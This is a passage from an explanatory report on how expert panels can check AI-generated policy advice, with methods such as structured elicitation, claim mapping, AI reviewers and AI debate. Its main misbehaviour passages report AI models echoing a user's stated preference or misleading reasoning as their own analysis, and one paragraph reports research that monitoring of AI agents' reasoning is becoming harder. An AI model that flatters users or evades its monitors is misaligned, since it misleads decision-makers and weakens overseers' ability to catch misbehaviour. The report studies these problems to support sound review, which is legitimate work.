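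WHO staff choose the outside experts. Copying this exactly would be risky, because the ministry office that bought an AI system has a reason to want the system's advice approved and so shouldn't choose the people who judge that advice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, separates nomination from selection. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected group of officers called the Bureau selects them. The Bureau then reports how far it met its aims for expertise, range of views, geography, gender balance and the mix of new and experienced people. A country could do the same on a smaller scale if ministries, universities, professional bodies and community groups nominated experts, and a small appointments committee with no stake in the AI system made the selection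 and published its reasons.

The chair needs different skills from the other members. WHO looks for someone who is good at leading groups to consensus and appraising evidence, and who has no financial interest in the topic. The chair should know the subject generally but not hold strong views on the measures under discussion. A vice-chair with complementary knowledge stands in when necessary.

The handbook also lists the kinds of people a group needs. Applied to three AI recommendations, the list might look like this.

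| Role | Closing schools | Rationing a reservoir | Changing a region's seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | Epidemiologist, virologist, disease modeller | Hydrologist, water chemist | Crop scientist, plant pathologist |
| People who would carry out the measure | Head teacher, hospital manager | Water utility engineer | Seed supplier, farm adviser |
| People who would live with it | Parent, care-home resident | Householder, irrigating farmer | Smallholder, food-bank manager |
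| Economist | Cost of lost work and schooling | Cost to firms and farms | Cost of a failed harvest |
| Specialist in methods | Expert in testing forecasts | The same person | The same person |

The methods specialist can serve on every panel, while the other members change with the subject. A small country might keep a permanent core of five or six people and a list of specialists who have agreed to join at a day's notice.

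People affected by a measure can notice problems that specialists overlook, but a seat on the panel doesn't guarantee them influence. For *Going into the black box*, Ingold, Gomez and colleagues (2024) observed 16 meetings and interviewed 13 participants as WHO updated its advice on HIV testing. They found the process open and inclusive, but some participants couldn't contribute equally because they had too little training in WHO's complex system for grading evidence. The handbook cites British experience showing that patients and other service users make critical contributions when they receive training and support. Training for a panel reviewing AI recommendations would also have to cover how to question a forecast.

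A panel's membership matters most where evidence is missing. In the HIV case, the evidence reviews focused on whether each measure worked and contained little on cost, fairness or whether people would accept it. The group also gave these factors great weight, so its members relied on their own judgment. One interviewee thought two groups with the same evidence could make different recommendations. This was a single guideline, but AI advice on a new virus or an unprecedented drought would leave similar gaps in the evidence.

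### Ties to the AI's developer

WHO defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence on someone's judgment. The conflict exists whether or not the person's judgment changes. An expert who owns shares in a vaccine company has a conflict when judging its vaccine, however honest the expert is. WHO staff therefore assess the interest rather than the person's character, asking how likely the interest is to influence the advice and how much harm biased advice could do.

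An expert who declares a conflict of interest still has it. Depending on how serious the conflict is, WHO may publish the interest and take no further action, exclude the expert from some discussions or decisions, or refuse the appointment. Panels reviewing AI recommendations can adapt this scale to experts' ties to the company that made the AI system.

| Tie | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Job with the developer, patent on the system, or more than $5,000 of the developer's shares | Cannot serve |
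| Partner or child who works for the developer | Cannot serve |
| Recent consulting work, speaking fees or research money from the developer | Declares it, and takes no part in judging that developer's system |
| Built a model or dataset behind the recommendation | Answers questions, then leaves before the decision |
| Similar ties to a competing developer | The same treatment |
| Strong public views for or against AI in government | May serve, alongside someone with different views |

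WHO already applies the $5,000 limit to shares in companies whose products a guideline covers, though the handbook says no evidence supports any particular threshold. Its declaration form also covers in-kind research support worth more than $1,000. For an AI panel, this should include free computing time or early access to a model. The IPCC's disclosure form lets people leave out broadly diversified funds they don't control. Without that exemption, almost anyone with a pension might have to declare shares in a technology company.

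The IPCC and WHO treat experts' opinions differently. The conflict policy of the IPCC (2024) classes a strongly held view as bias, which selectors should balance with other perspectives. Under this policy, a conflict requires the possibility of direct material gain. WHO also counts intellectual conflicts, such as having written a key study behind a recommendation, and may limit that person's role. The WHO rule seems safer for reviewing AI advice, because an epidemiologist whose own model the AI relied on may find it hard to see the model's errors. But that epidemiologist also knows the model best, so the panel should question them before limiting their role.

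If a government uses only one developer's system, an expert who must step aside from every decision about that system can't usefully serve. Strict conflict-of-interest rules can also exclude people with scarce knowledge. Oweke points out that four of the 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI work mainly for large American technology companies, even though governments broadly agreed that the panel should be protected from the industry. The IPCC lets an author with an unresolved conflict continue only in exceptional cases, when the author's contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable. It then publishes the conflict and its reasons for making the exception.

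A panel can often get the developer's knowledge without making the developer a member. Under the WHO's internal manual, company representatives may contribute only where their information or opinions are essential. Every interested company must have an equal chance to contribute, and the guideline must report their participation. Company representatives may never attend the meetings that decide the final recommendations. An AI developer could likewise explain in writing what data its system used and where it has failed before, and competitors and independent testers could reply.

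Interests change, so members should update their declarations at every meeting, as WHO asks. If a member takes a job with the developer during a review, a substitute from the same discipline should take over. The panel can appoint substitutes in advance and have them read the same papers. For ordinary turnover, twelve members could serve three-year terms, with four leaving each year, so that the panel always has experienced people. The appointing committee should also list the grounds for early removal, such as hiding an interest or repeatedly missing meetings. If a minister can dismiss a member after an unwelcome verdict, the other members will feel pressure to give the verdicts the minister wants.

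### What governments decide and what scientists decide

In the IPCC, governments agree on a report's outline, schedule and budget, and scientists write the chapters. Other experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and then governments and experts comment on the second draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors. They check that the authors deal properly with the comments.

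At the end, governments accept the long report as a whole but approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The summary must be consistent with the underlying chapters, and the procedures call for consulting the coordinating lead authors to ensure this. Authors should also avoid acting for a government in approving text they helped write.

A panel reviewing AI advice could use this separation. The deciding body would set the question and the deadline, and could ask for clearer wording, but couldn't change the panel's estimates. The panel would be responsible for its findings, including any disagreement. The law determines who must then act on them.

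The IPCC works too slowly to be useful in an outbreak, and its member governments can block agreement for years. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on the timeline for the next set of reports. When the session resumed in December, they agreed on the 2027 budget but put off the timeline again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The main dispute, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), is whether to finish all three reports in 2028, in time for the next review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, or spread the work over 2028 and 2029. A government that wants a review within three days should therefore agree on the timetable before it has a particular recommendation to argue about.

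### Two teams, one outbreak

The Dutch bird-flu simulation mentioned earlier shows what can happen when disciplines advise separately. The researchers invited 81 experts. Twenty-two took part in the first exercise in April 2024 and 19 in the second that May, with 11 attending both. In the April scenario, a new variant of bird flu had put two children in hospital and infected six of their contacts, as well as pigs on nearby farms. The organisers put virologists, vets, epidemiologists and other health specialists on one team, and economists, sociologists and experts in communication and behaviour on the other.

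The health ministry sent the biomedical and societal teams the same request, which named two goals: protecting access to healthcare and keeping society and the economy running. The biomedical team proposed a local lockdown for the pupils of affected schools and their families, while the societal team explicitly rejected closing schools. Each team had concentrated on the goal closest to its own field without saying so.

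The biomedical and societal teams also disagreed about how serious the situation was. The societal team had no biomedical interpretation of the outbreak, so its members invented their own best and worst cases, which differed from the biomedical team's. The biomedical team could start from existing outbreak guidelines, and most of its measures would take effect within days. The societal team had few such guidelines, and much of its advice would take longer to carry out.

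The mixed groups in the afternoon exposed what each side had missed. Biomedical experts explained why they wanted to act while there were still few cases, and one member of the societal team wished the group had known earlier how serious the situation was. Societal experts described the mental and social damage that closures could cause, which led the biomedical experts to reconsider some measures. One group also noticed that calling a lockdown a "standstill" hid its impact. In April, the members of one mixed group soon understood each other, while those in another struggled to find common ground.

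In the May scenario, 134 people were infected and two had died. The biomedical team now proposed a national lockdown of at least a month, while the societal team wanted to start with measures the public would support, such as working from home. The mixed groups had fewer points to discuss than in April. This may be because both teams had received the same best and worst cases beforehand, but those cases were also more alarming and many experts had met before.

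*Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* is a qualitative study that didn't test whether mixed groups give better advice. The researchers recruited from their own network and interpreted notes of the discussions. The mixed session always came second, so the extra time may explain some of what came out of it. Nobody could compare the advice with a real outcome, and the experts worked without live data or pressure from politicians and the media. The exercise still gives good reason to provide every member with the same basic facts early on. It is weaker evidence for having them discuss everything together from the start, because the separate sessions made the disagreements visible.

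### Collecting judgments step by step

Structured elicitation is a way of getting estimates from experts without letting the most senior or talkative person set the answer. Its best-known form, Delphi, came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes how seven experts estimated the number of atomic bombs needed to cripple American arms production. They answered a series of questionnaires without meeting and received controlled feedback between rounds. Their answers moved closer together, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate.

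The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Here is how a panel could use it to review the invented example in which an AI recommends closing schools for four weeks and predicts 30% fewer deaths.

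1. **Write a question with one possible meaning.** "Will closures work?" is too vague. A better version asks by what percentage closing every school for four weeks from Monday would change the number of deaths over the next three months, compared with leaving them open.

2. **Collect private estimates with reasons.** Ideally before seeing the AI's figure, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the chance that the truth lies within the range. They also write down their evidence.

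3. **Put the ranges on the same scale.** Suppose an expert's best estimate is a 20% cut in deaths, with a range of 5% to 35% and 60% confidence. To compare it with other people's 80% ranges, the coordinator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80 ÷ 60. The range becomes 0% to 40%.

4. **Share the answers without names.** Six experts estimate cuts of 30%, 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% and −4%, where the minus sign means more deaths. The average is 21%.

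5. **Discuss the differences.** The facilitator asks for the reasons behind the high and low answers. It turns out that two people estimated infections instead of deaths. The expert who expects more deaths explains that many local children would spend the day with their grandparents.

6. **Revise in private.** The new estimates are 20%, 18%, 15%, 15%, 12% and −2%. Nobody has to defend an earlier answer in public or agree with the chair.

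7. **Combine the estimates.** The simplest way is to average the best estimates, which gives 13%, and then average the two ends of the ranges.

8. **Record the dissent.** The deciding body receives the 13%, the spread, and the warning about grandparents from the expert who still expects a small rise in deaths. It also receives the first-round answers, which show how much the discussion changed people's minds.

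The panel now has a forecast well below the AI's, but it must still decide whether to accept the recommendation. WHO expects its groups to decide by consensus, and they must agree beforehand on how to decide and what to do if consensus fails. An AI panel could set a two-thirds vote as its fallback and publish the minority's reasons. Under IPCC rules, review editors must ensure that an annex to the report describes any significant scientific differences that remain.

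### Which methods have done better

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups beat the simple average of separate judgments in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods. Many laboratory versions also differed a good deal from the original technique, so these counts are better evidence for using some structure than for using Delphi in particular.

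In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on a task closer to a panel's work. They asked 76 people to predict 14 future events and conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, then compared the predictions with what happened. Combined group estimates almost always did better than individual ones, and the discussion and second round improved the judgments further. The participants worked remotely, which would help a panel that has to meet at short notice.

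Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers. Experts answer these before the real question, giving for each a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. They score higher if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as it should, and if their ranges are narrow. An expert whose ranges contain nine of ten true answers will usually count for far more than one whose ranges contain four.

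In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 applications of this method. They set the weights with most of the test questions and used the rest to check the result. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. The gain came from narrower ranges, as equal weights were statistically more accurate on the questions held back. Cooke had an interest in the method's success, but the paper openly reports its lower accuracy.

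A panel can sensibly start by weighting its experts equally. Weighting them by their performance on test questions becomes more attractive once the panel has enough good ones, such as questions about the course of past outbreaks in the same region. Performance weights should apply only to forecasts, not to value judgments.

### When twelve experts count as three

Averaging works because one expert's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. If all the experts rely on the same faulty case counts, they err in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove the error. The correlation r measures how closely two experts' errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

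Suppose that each of n experts has errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Fully independent experts would have an average with variance σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would do as well as the real panel:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

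Twelve experts with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.8 independent experts (12 ÷ 4.3). Doubling the panel to 24 raises this only to 3.0, and 100 experts would count as 3.3. The number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation, however many people join. Six experts with a correlation of 0.1 count as 4, so their combined judgment would be more accurate than that of the hundred if the experts were individually as accurate. A panel with four epidemiologists trained on the same models may therefore gain more by replacing one of them with someone trained differently than by adding a fifth.

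A shared AI briefing can make experts' errors more correlated, even when the experts come from different disciplines. In a simple model, each of the 12 experts takes a weighted average of their own estimate and the figure in the briefing. The briefing is as accurate as a single expert, and its error is unrelated to theirs.

| Weight on the AI's figure | Correlation between experts | Effective number | Typical error of the panel's average (one unaided expert = 1) |
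|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.37 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.93 | 1.1 | 0.76 |

Giving the briefing a little weight makes the panel more accurate, because the AI adds an independent source of information. At 75% weight, the 12 experts nearly agree but do worse than they would have without the briefing. An observer might mistake that agreement for strong confirmation. A briefing much more accurate than any expert would deserve more weight. But if the same system wrote both the recommendation and the briefing, both may contain the same error, and the experts would adopt the error they are supposed to find.

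The panel's support office can limit the problem by having human analysts prepare the basic facts and by giving some members the original data instead of a summary. Briefings from several AI systems help only to the extent that the systems make different mistakes. The office can also look for shared errors in the answers to Cooke's test questions. If 10 of the 12 members overestimate the same past outbreaks, they probably rely on similar data or assumptions, and the next member should be someone who relies on different ones.

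## Checking whether a recommendation is sound

An expert panel can agree on a recommendation and still be wrong if nobody has checked the claims behind it. Checking takes seven steps: restating the question, listing the claims that the recommended action depends on, tracing each claim to its source, rerunning the calculations, testing the assumptions, looking for options the AI left out, and recording what remains unchecked. Following this order saves time because there is little point in rerunning a forecast that answers the wrong question.

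### The question, the claims and their sources

In the invented example, an AI system recommends closing every school in a region for four weeks and predicts 30% fewer deaths. If officials asked the system only how long to close the schools, they still don't know whether closing them is a good idea. WHO's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) recommends narrow questions that name a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. The panel might ask how a four-week closure, compared with keeping schools open with weekly testing, would change deaths and missed school days among the region's two million people. The comparison is easy to forget, but a closure that cuts deaths by 30% compared with doing nothing might cut them by only 5% compared with weekly testing.

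The panel should also read the exact prompt that officials gave the system, because a user's opinion can change the answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 published medical cases and 21 variants of eight AI models. Each model diagnosed the patient without help, then again after reading a doctor's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. When the models read an expert's reasoning, the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain was probably copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. When they read misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing.

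If a minister's office tells the system that it favours closing schools, the system may return that preference as if it were analysis. A panel member can ask again without the hint and compare the answers. It also helps to ask many times and keep only the suggestions that recur. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, models repeated, on average, 32% of a misleading doctor's most dangerous suggestions, which clinicians had judged could lead to death. When the researchers kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the figure fell to 5%. This filter can remove a good idea that comes up rarely, and it keeps any mistake that the model makes every time.

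Next, someone lists the claims that would change the decision if they were false. A long AI report on schools may contain 200 claims, but the decision may depend on only five:

- each infected person currently infects 1.2 others;
- a fifth of transmission happens through schools;
- pupils won't mix elsewhere if schools close;
- hospitals will run out of beds without a closure;
- schools can close safely by Monday.

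For each of these, a reviewer opens the original source, finds the passage or the data, and decides whether it supports the claim for this disease and this region. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that attaching a paper to a claim establishes nothing until somebody has read the paper. A real source may have measured something else, such as sending pupils home while the building stays open. A citation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians' resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35% when the advice included a citation.

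Some claims may have no source. WHO warns that language models can produce fabricated or unverifiable information, so reviewers should treat every unsourced number as unknown until they find it elsewhere.

### Rerunning the forecast

A reviewer can start by running the AI's own code on the same data to see whether it produces the number in the recommendation. This catches copying errors, but a faulty model will give the same faulty number twice. A specialist should therefore also work out a rough version independently. For the school closure, one line is enough to begin with:

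reproduction number with schools closed = R × (1 − s × (1 − m))

R is the reproduction number with schools open, s is the share of transmission that happens through schools, and m is the share of that transmission that moves elsewhere when they close. Suppose the AI used R = 1.2 and s = 20%, and assumed m = 0. If five days pass between one infection and the next, about 5.6 rounds of transmission happen in four weeks.

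| Schools | School transmission that moves elsewhere | Reproduction number | Daily infections after four weeks (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | – | 1.20 | 2.8 |
| Closed | None | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Closed | One-third | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| Closed | Two-thirds | 1.12 | 1.9 |

The outbreak shrinks only if less than a sixth of school transmission moves elsewhere. Closing schools slows the outbreak in all three cases, but in the last two it is still growing when the schools reopen. The panel now knows to investigate m, and can probably learn more about it from parents, head teachers and records of earlier closures than from another run of the AI's model.

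The rough version ignores growing immunity and differences between age groups, so it can't replace the full forecast. If the two differ widely, someone has to find out why. The panel can test other assumptions in the same way, by finding the value at which the decision would change and asking the relevant expert whether the true value could lie beyond it.

### Options the AI left out

A recommendation can contain only true claims and still omit a better option. WHO's discussion paper describes several ways AI could narrow what policymakers see. A system may overlook problems among people who rarely appear in its data. If its target is easy to measure, such as deaths, it may neglect community well-being, which is harder to measure. It may also favour interventions that worked in the past, miss effects on other areas of policy, and leave out local or Indigenous knowledge that was never recorded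 in a database.

The paper lists these risks without measuring how often they occur, and human advisers have some of the same habits. An easy partial remedy is for two or three panel members to write down their own options before reading the AI's. A head teacher might suggest closing only the upper years, and a laboratory manager might suggest weekly testing, which worked almost as well as distance learning in the Italian model. Someone can also ask the AI for the best plan under a different goal, such as the fewest missed school days for the same number of deaths.

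WHO also recommends pilot projects, multidisciplinary panels and treating AI findings as provisional. A pilot is particularly useful when the missing information is about how people behave, since no reviewer can find that in the AI's sources.

### Recording what remains unchecked

Celik and Al-Hashimi's map of claims can hold the results of all these checks. It has six kinds of entry, joined by arrows that show how each one bears on the others.

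| Entry | In the school example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would a closure prevent more deaths than weekly testing? | Agreed with the health authority |
| Claim | A closure cuts deaths by 30% | A modeller is rerunning the forecast |
| Source | Contact-tracing records from classrooms | An epidemiologist has read them |
| Assumption | Pupils won't mix elsewhere | Unchecked |
| Test | A survey of 500 parents | Due on Friday |
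| Outcome | Close the schools from Monday | Waiting for the survey |

The map shows whether a person or an AI contributed each entry and who must check the important ones. It records an entry's origin separately from the evidence for it, because experts can be wrong and an AI's claim can become reliable after an independent check.

Celik and Al-Hashimi's rule applies at what they call decision gates, where someone must either check the remaining claims or accept the risk. The panel's vote on the school closure is one such gate. If the survey arrives after the vote and shows that most pupils would spend the day together anyway, both the forecast and the recommendation go back for review.

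A map can also expose circular evidence. Suppose the AI's report cites a ministry briefing for the share of infections in schools, and the ministry took that figure from an earlier AI report. The claim appears to have two sources, but neither is independent. Celik and Al-Hashimi similarly warn about AI systems that agree with each other after using the same sources, methods or earlier outputs.

AI agents can draft the map and flag the entries that a correction affects, but people have to confirm the links and decide what counts as checked. The method is an untested proposal. Its inventors warn that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look authoritative, and that a check may have been superficial even though it is recorded as done. A panel with two days should probably map only the five or ten claims that could change its decision.

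### Which evidence deserves more weight

A panel may have several kinds of evidence for the same claim. This table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own explanation | A list of claims and steps to check | It may not describe how the system reached its answer |
| Back-test on past cases | A record of accuracy where the outcomes are known | The AI may have met the outcomes in its training data |
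| Independent reproduction | Another team reaches the same result with its own code and, ideally, its own data | Both teams may make the same false assumption |
| Prospective test | A record of predictions made before anyone knew the outcome | A few predictions may come true by luck |
| Trial | A comparison between similar groups with and without the measure | Conditions in the trial may differ from those in the region |

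This order is only a default, since a back-test on 30 floods can be more informative than a trial in two villages. Different kinds of evidence also support different conclusions. A prospective test can show that a system forecasts deaths well, but showing that closing schools prevented deaths requires a comparison with similar places where schools stayed open. Back-tests, such as having an AI system choose flu-vaccine strains for past seasons, need special care with language models, which may have been trained on reports of how those seasons turned out.

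The AI's explanation is the last thing to check because a language model writes it in the same way as any other text. The explanation can be plausible without describing the computation that produced the answer. In a medical experiment by Lopez and colleagues, models included doctors' suggestions in their own diagnoses despite instructions to work independently. A reader could easily have mistaken those suggestions for the model's own conclusions, and a panel could be misled in the same way.

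A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The institute was studying whether monitors can catch misbehaving AI agents, which is a different task from judging policy advice. A panel can still use an explanation to find claims worth checking, but it shouldn't count a clear explanation as evidence that those claims are true.

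### Using AI to reject bad recommendations

If only one recommendation in ten is sound, experts will spend most of their time on bad ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a filter called OSVerify for mathematical solutions with this problem. It separates finding possible errors from deciding whether they matter:

1. The program divides a solution into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is already too small to split.
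2. An error proposer, which is an AI model, examines the whole solution and then each part. It lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. At this stage, false alarms do little harm.
3. A validator, also an AI model, receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this judgment 16 times.
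4. Each error's score is the share of those judgments that called it substantial. The solution gets the score of its worst error.
5. The program rejects the solution if the score reaches a set threshold. The threshold should be high enough to keep nearly all correct solutions, and experts review everything that passes.

The idea behind the design is that testing one specific objection is easier than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues calculate the amount of human work that remains as

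reviews per sound candidate = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ (p(1 − FNR))

Here p is the share of all candidates that are sound. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unsound candidates that the filter rejects. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of sound candidates that it rejects. The 1 counts the sound candidate itself, and the remaining term is the number of unsound candidates that experts read for each sound one that reaches them.

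Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are sound, and that a filter removes 60% of the unsound ones and 5% of the sound ones. On average, 36 unsound and 9.5 sound ones remain. Experts then review about 4.8 recommendations for each sound one, down from 10 without the filter. At 24 expert-hours per review, that saves about 125 expert-hours per sound recommendation. If half of all recommendations were sound, the same filter would only cut the number of reviews per sound recommendation from 2 to about 1.4.

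A low number of reviews doesn't prove that a filter is good. A filter that removes 90% of bad recommendations but also half of the good ones would need only 2.8 reviews per good recommendation, because the formula leaves out the good ones that never reach an expert. Nie and colleagues therefore first limit the share of good recommendations that the filter may lose, then try to reject as many bad ones as possible.

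The researchers compared OSVerify with asking the same AI model for repeated verdicts on the whole solution. While losing at most 5% of correct solutions, OSVerify left 46% fewer incorrect ones for human review, on average across three sets of problems. Extra training for the validator raised this reduction to 57%. On research-level problems, the version without extra training rejected 58% of incorrect solutions, compared with 36% for repeated verdicts. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same solutions they used to measure performance, so a panel that has to set its threshold in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

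All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof and experts can usually agree that it does. What counts as a substantial error is less clear in policy. A school closure plan might still work despite a wrong count of hospital beds, but fail because parents ignore it. Setting the threshold also requires a set of past recommendations that experts know to be sound, and few governments will have one.

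Even in mathematics, a real error does not always overturn the conclusion. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 of OpenAI's mathematical preprints. The software found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. A panel can divide the work the same way without the software by having one member list objections freely and another, who raised none of them, sort them into unfounded, minor and substantial.

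### What AI reviewers notice and miss

AI can also criticise a recommendation and leave the decision to people. The most detailed evidence on this comes from scientific peer review. In a study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' official human reviewers and others from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

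| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2 had a statistically clear lead on the combined standard. The human reviewers could make any number of criticisms, but each AI was limited to five per paper, which may have led it to choose its strongest. Newer models have since replaced all three.

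About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review, and 82% of these were correct. The AI reviewers sometimes read the papers' computer code, which one scientist admitted rarely having time to do. A policy panel could also use AI to read the code when a forecast depends on thousands of lines of it.

Three similar AI models count as fewer than three independent reviewers, as do three experts whose errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers, and found that both made the same point 21% of the time when the reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% when they were human. Together, the three models in the study criticised 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewers criticised, but made only 46% of the same specific criticisms.

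The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was misjudging what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the CERN laboratory routinely keeps internal. Another common weakness was claiming that something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, though the paper described the correction and gave its equation. A policy panel should therefore have someone who knows the field check each AI criticism before counting it against a recommendation.

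*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. People valued the AI reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but also found factual errors and misreadings in them. Experts can't always spot such mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos. Experts caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the AI's output, and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct judgments.

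A shared critique may also make reviewers think alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who used the same AI critique of a paper scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, but a panel can avoid the risk by having members write their own criticisms before reading the shared one.

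### Letting two AI systems argue

In an AI debate, two systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right, in the hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people who judged claims about Covid-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions they questioned two debating AI systems over three rounds, and in others a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer and so was wrong about half the time.

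Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran similar experiments with 507 people and little-known scientific topics. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about their topic. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after each kind of help.

| Experiment | Help from AI | Before | After |
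|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

A single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the person was initially right. In the Covid-19 experiment, about half of the people in that position switched to the wrong answer when nobody argued against the adviser. These averages understate how useful one adviser can be, because a real AI adviser should be right more than half the time.

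Group discussion did not improve accuracy in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. After people read a debate, 63.0% of their answers were correct, and after they discussed it in a group for three to ten minutes, 62.2% were. Short conversations between non-experts are a weak test of expert deliberation, but the result supports collecting private answers before any discussion, as the IDEA protocol does. Even with weighted voting, about a third of the group answers were wrong.

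Replacing the human judges with AI is riskier than it looks from average accuracy. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with humanlike profiles were 78.5% accurate, better than people. But in the later experiments, debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. The accuracy of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

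Debate can also fail when one side makes a false argument so complicated that the other can't refute it efficiently. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even true evidence can mislead, because a debater can choose how to frame it. "Deaths fall by 30%" and "deaths fall from 10 to 7 in a region of two million" may describe the same forecast, but they will probably affect a panel differently.

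Checking recommendations may become harder as AI grows more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of different forms of oversight in four games. Debate was the most successful, but every form worked less often as the system under review grew stronger.

A panel should use debates for narrow factual disputes, such as whether pupils mixed outside school during the last closure. The experiments measured success on questions with a known correct answer, and there is no such answer to whether a region should close its schools.

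## Detecting and reducing rubber-stamping

A panel can have good experts and sound methods and still approve recommendations that nobody has checked. Its paperwork may look the same as a careful panel's, because both panels meet, sign off and send an approval to the deciding body. To tell them apart, someone has to measure how often the panel catches mistakes. If it misses many, the remedy depends on why its members stopped checking.

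### Approval in name only

A well-documented case of rubber-stamping comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica described a Cigna system called PxDx, in which an algorithm flagged tests and treatments that the company did not pay for in cases of the patient's illness. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Internal documents showed that they rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

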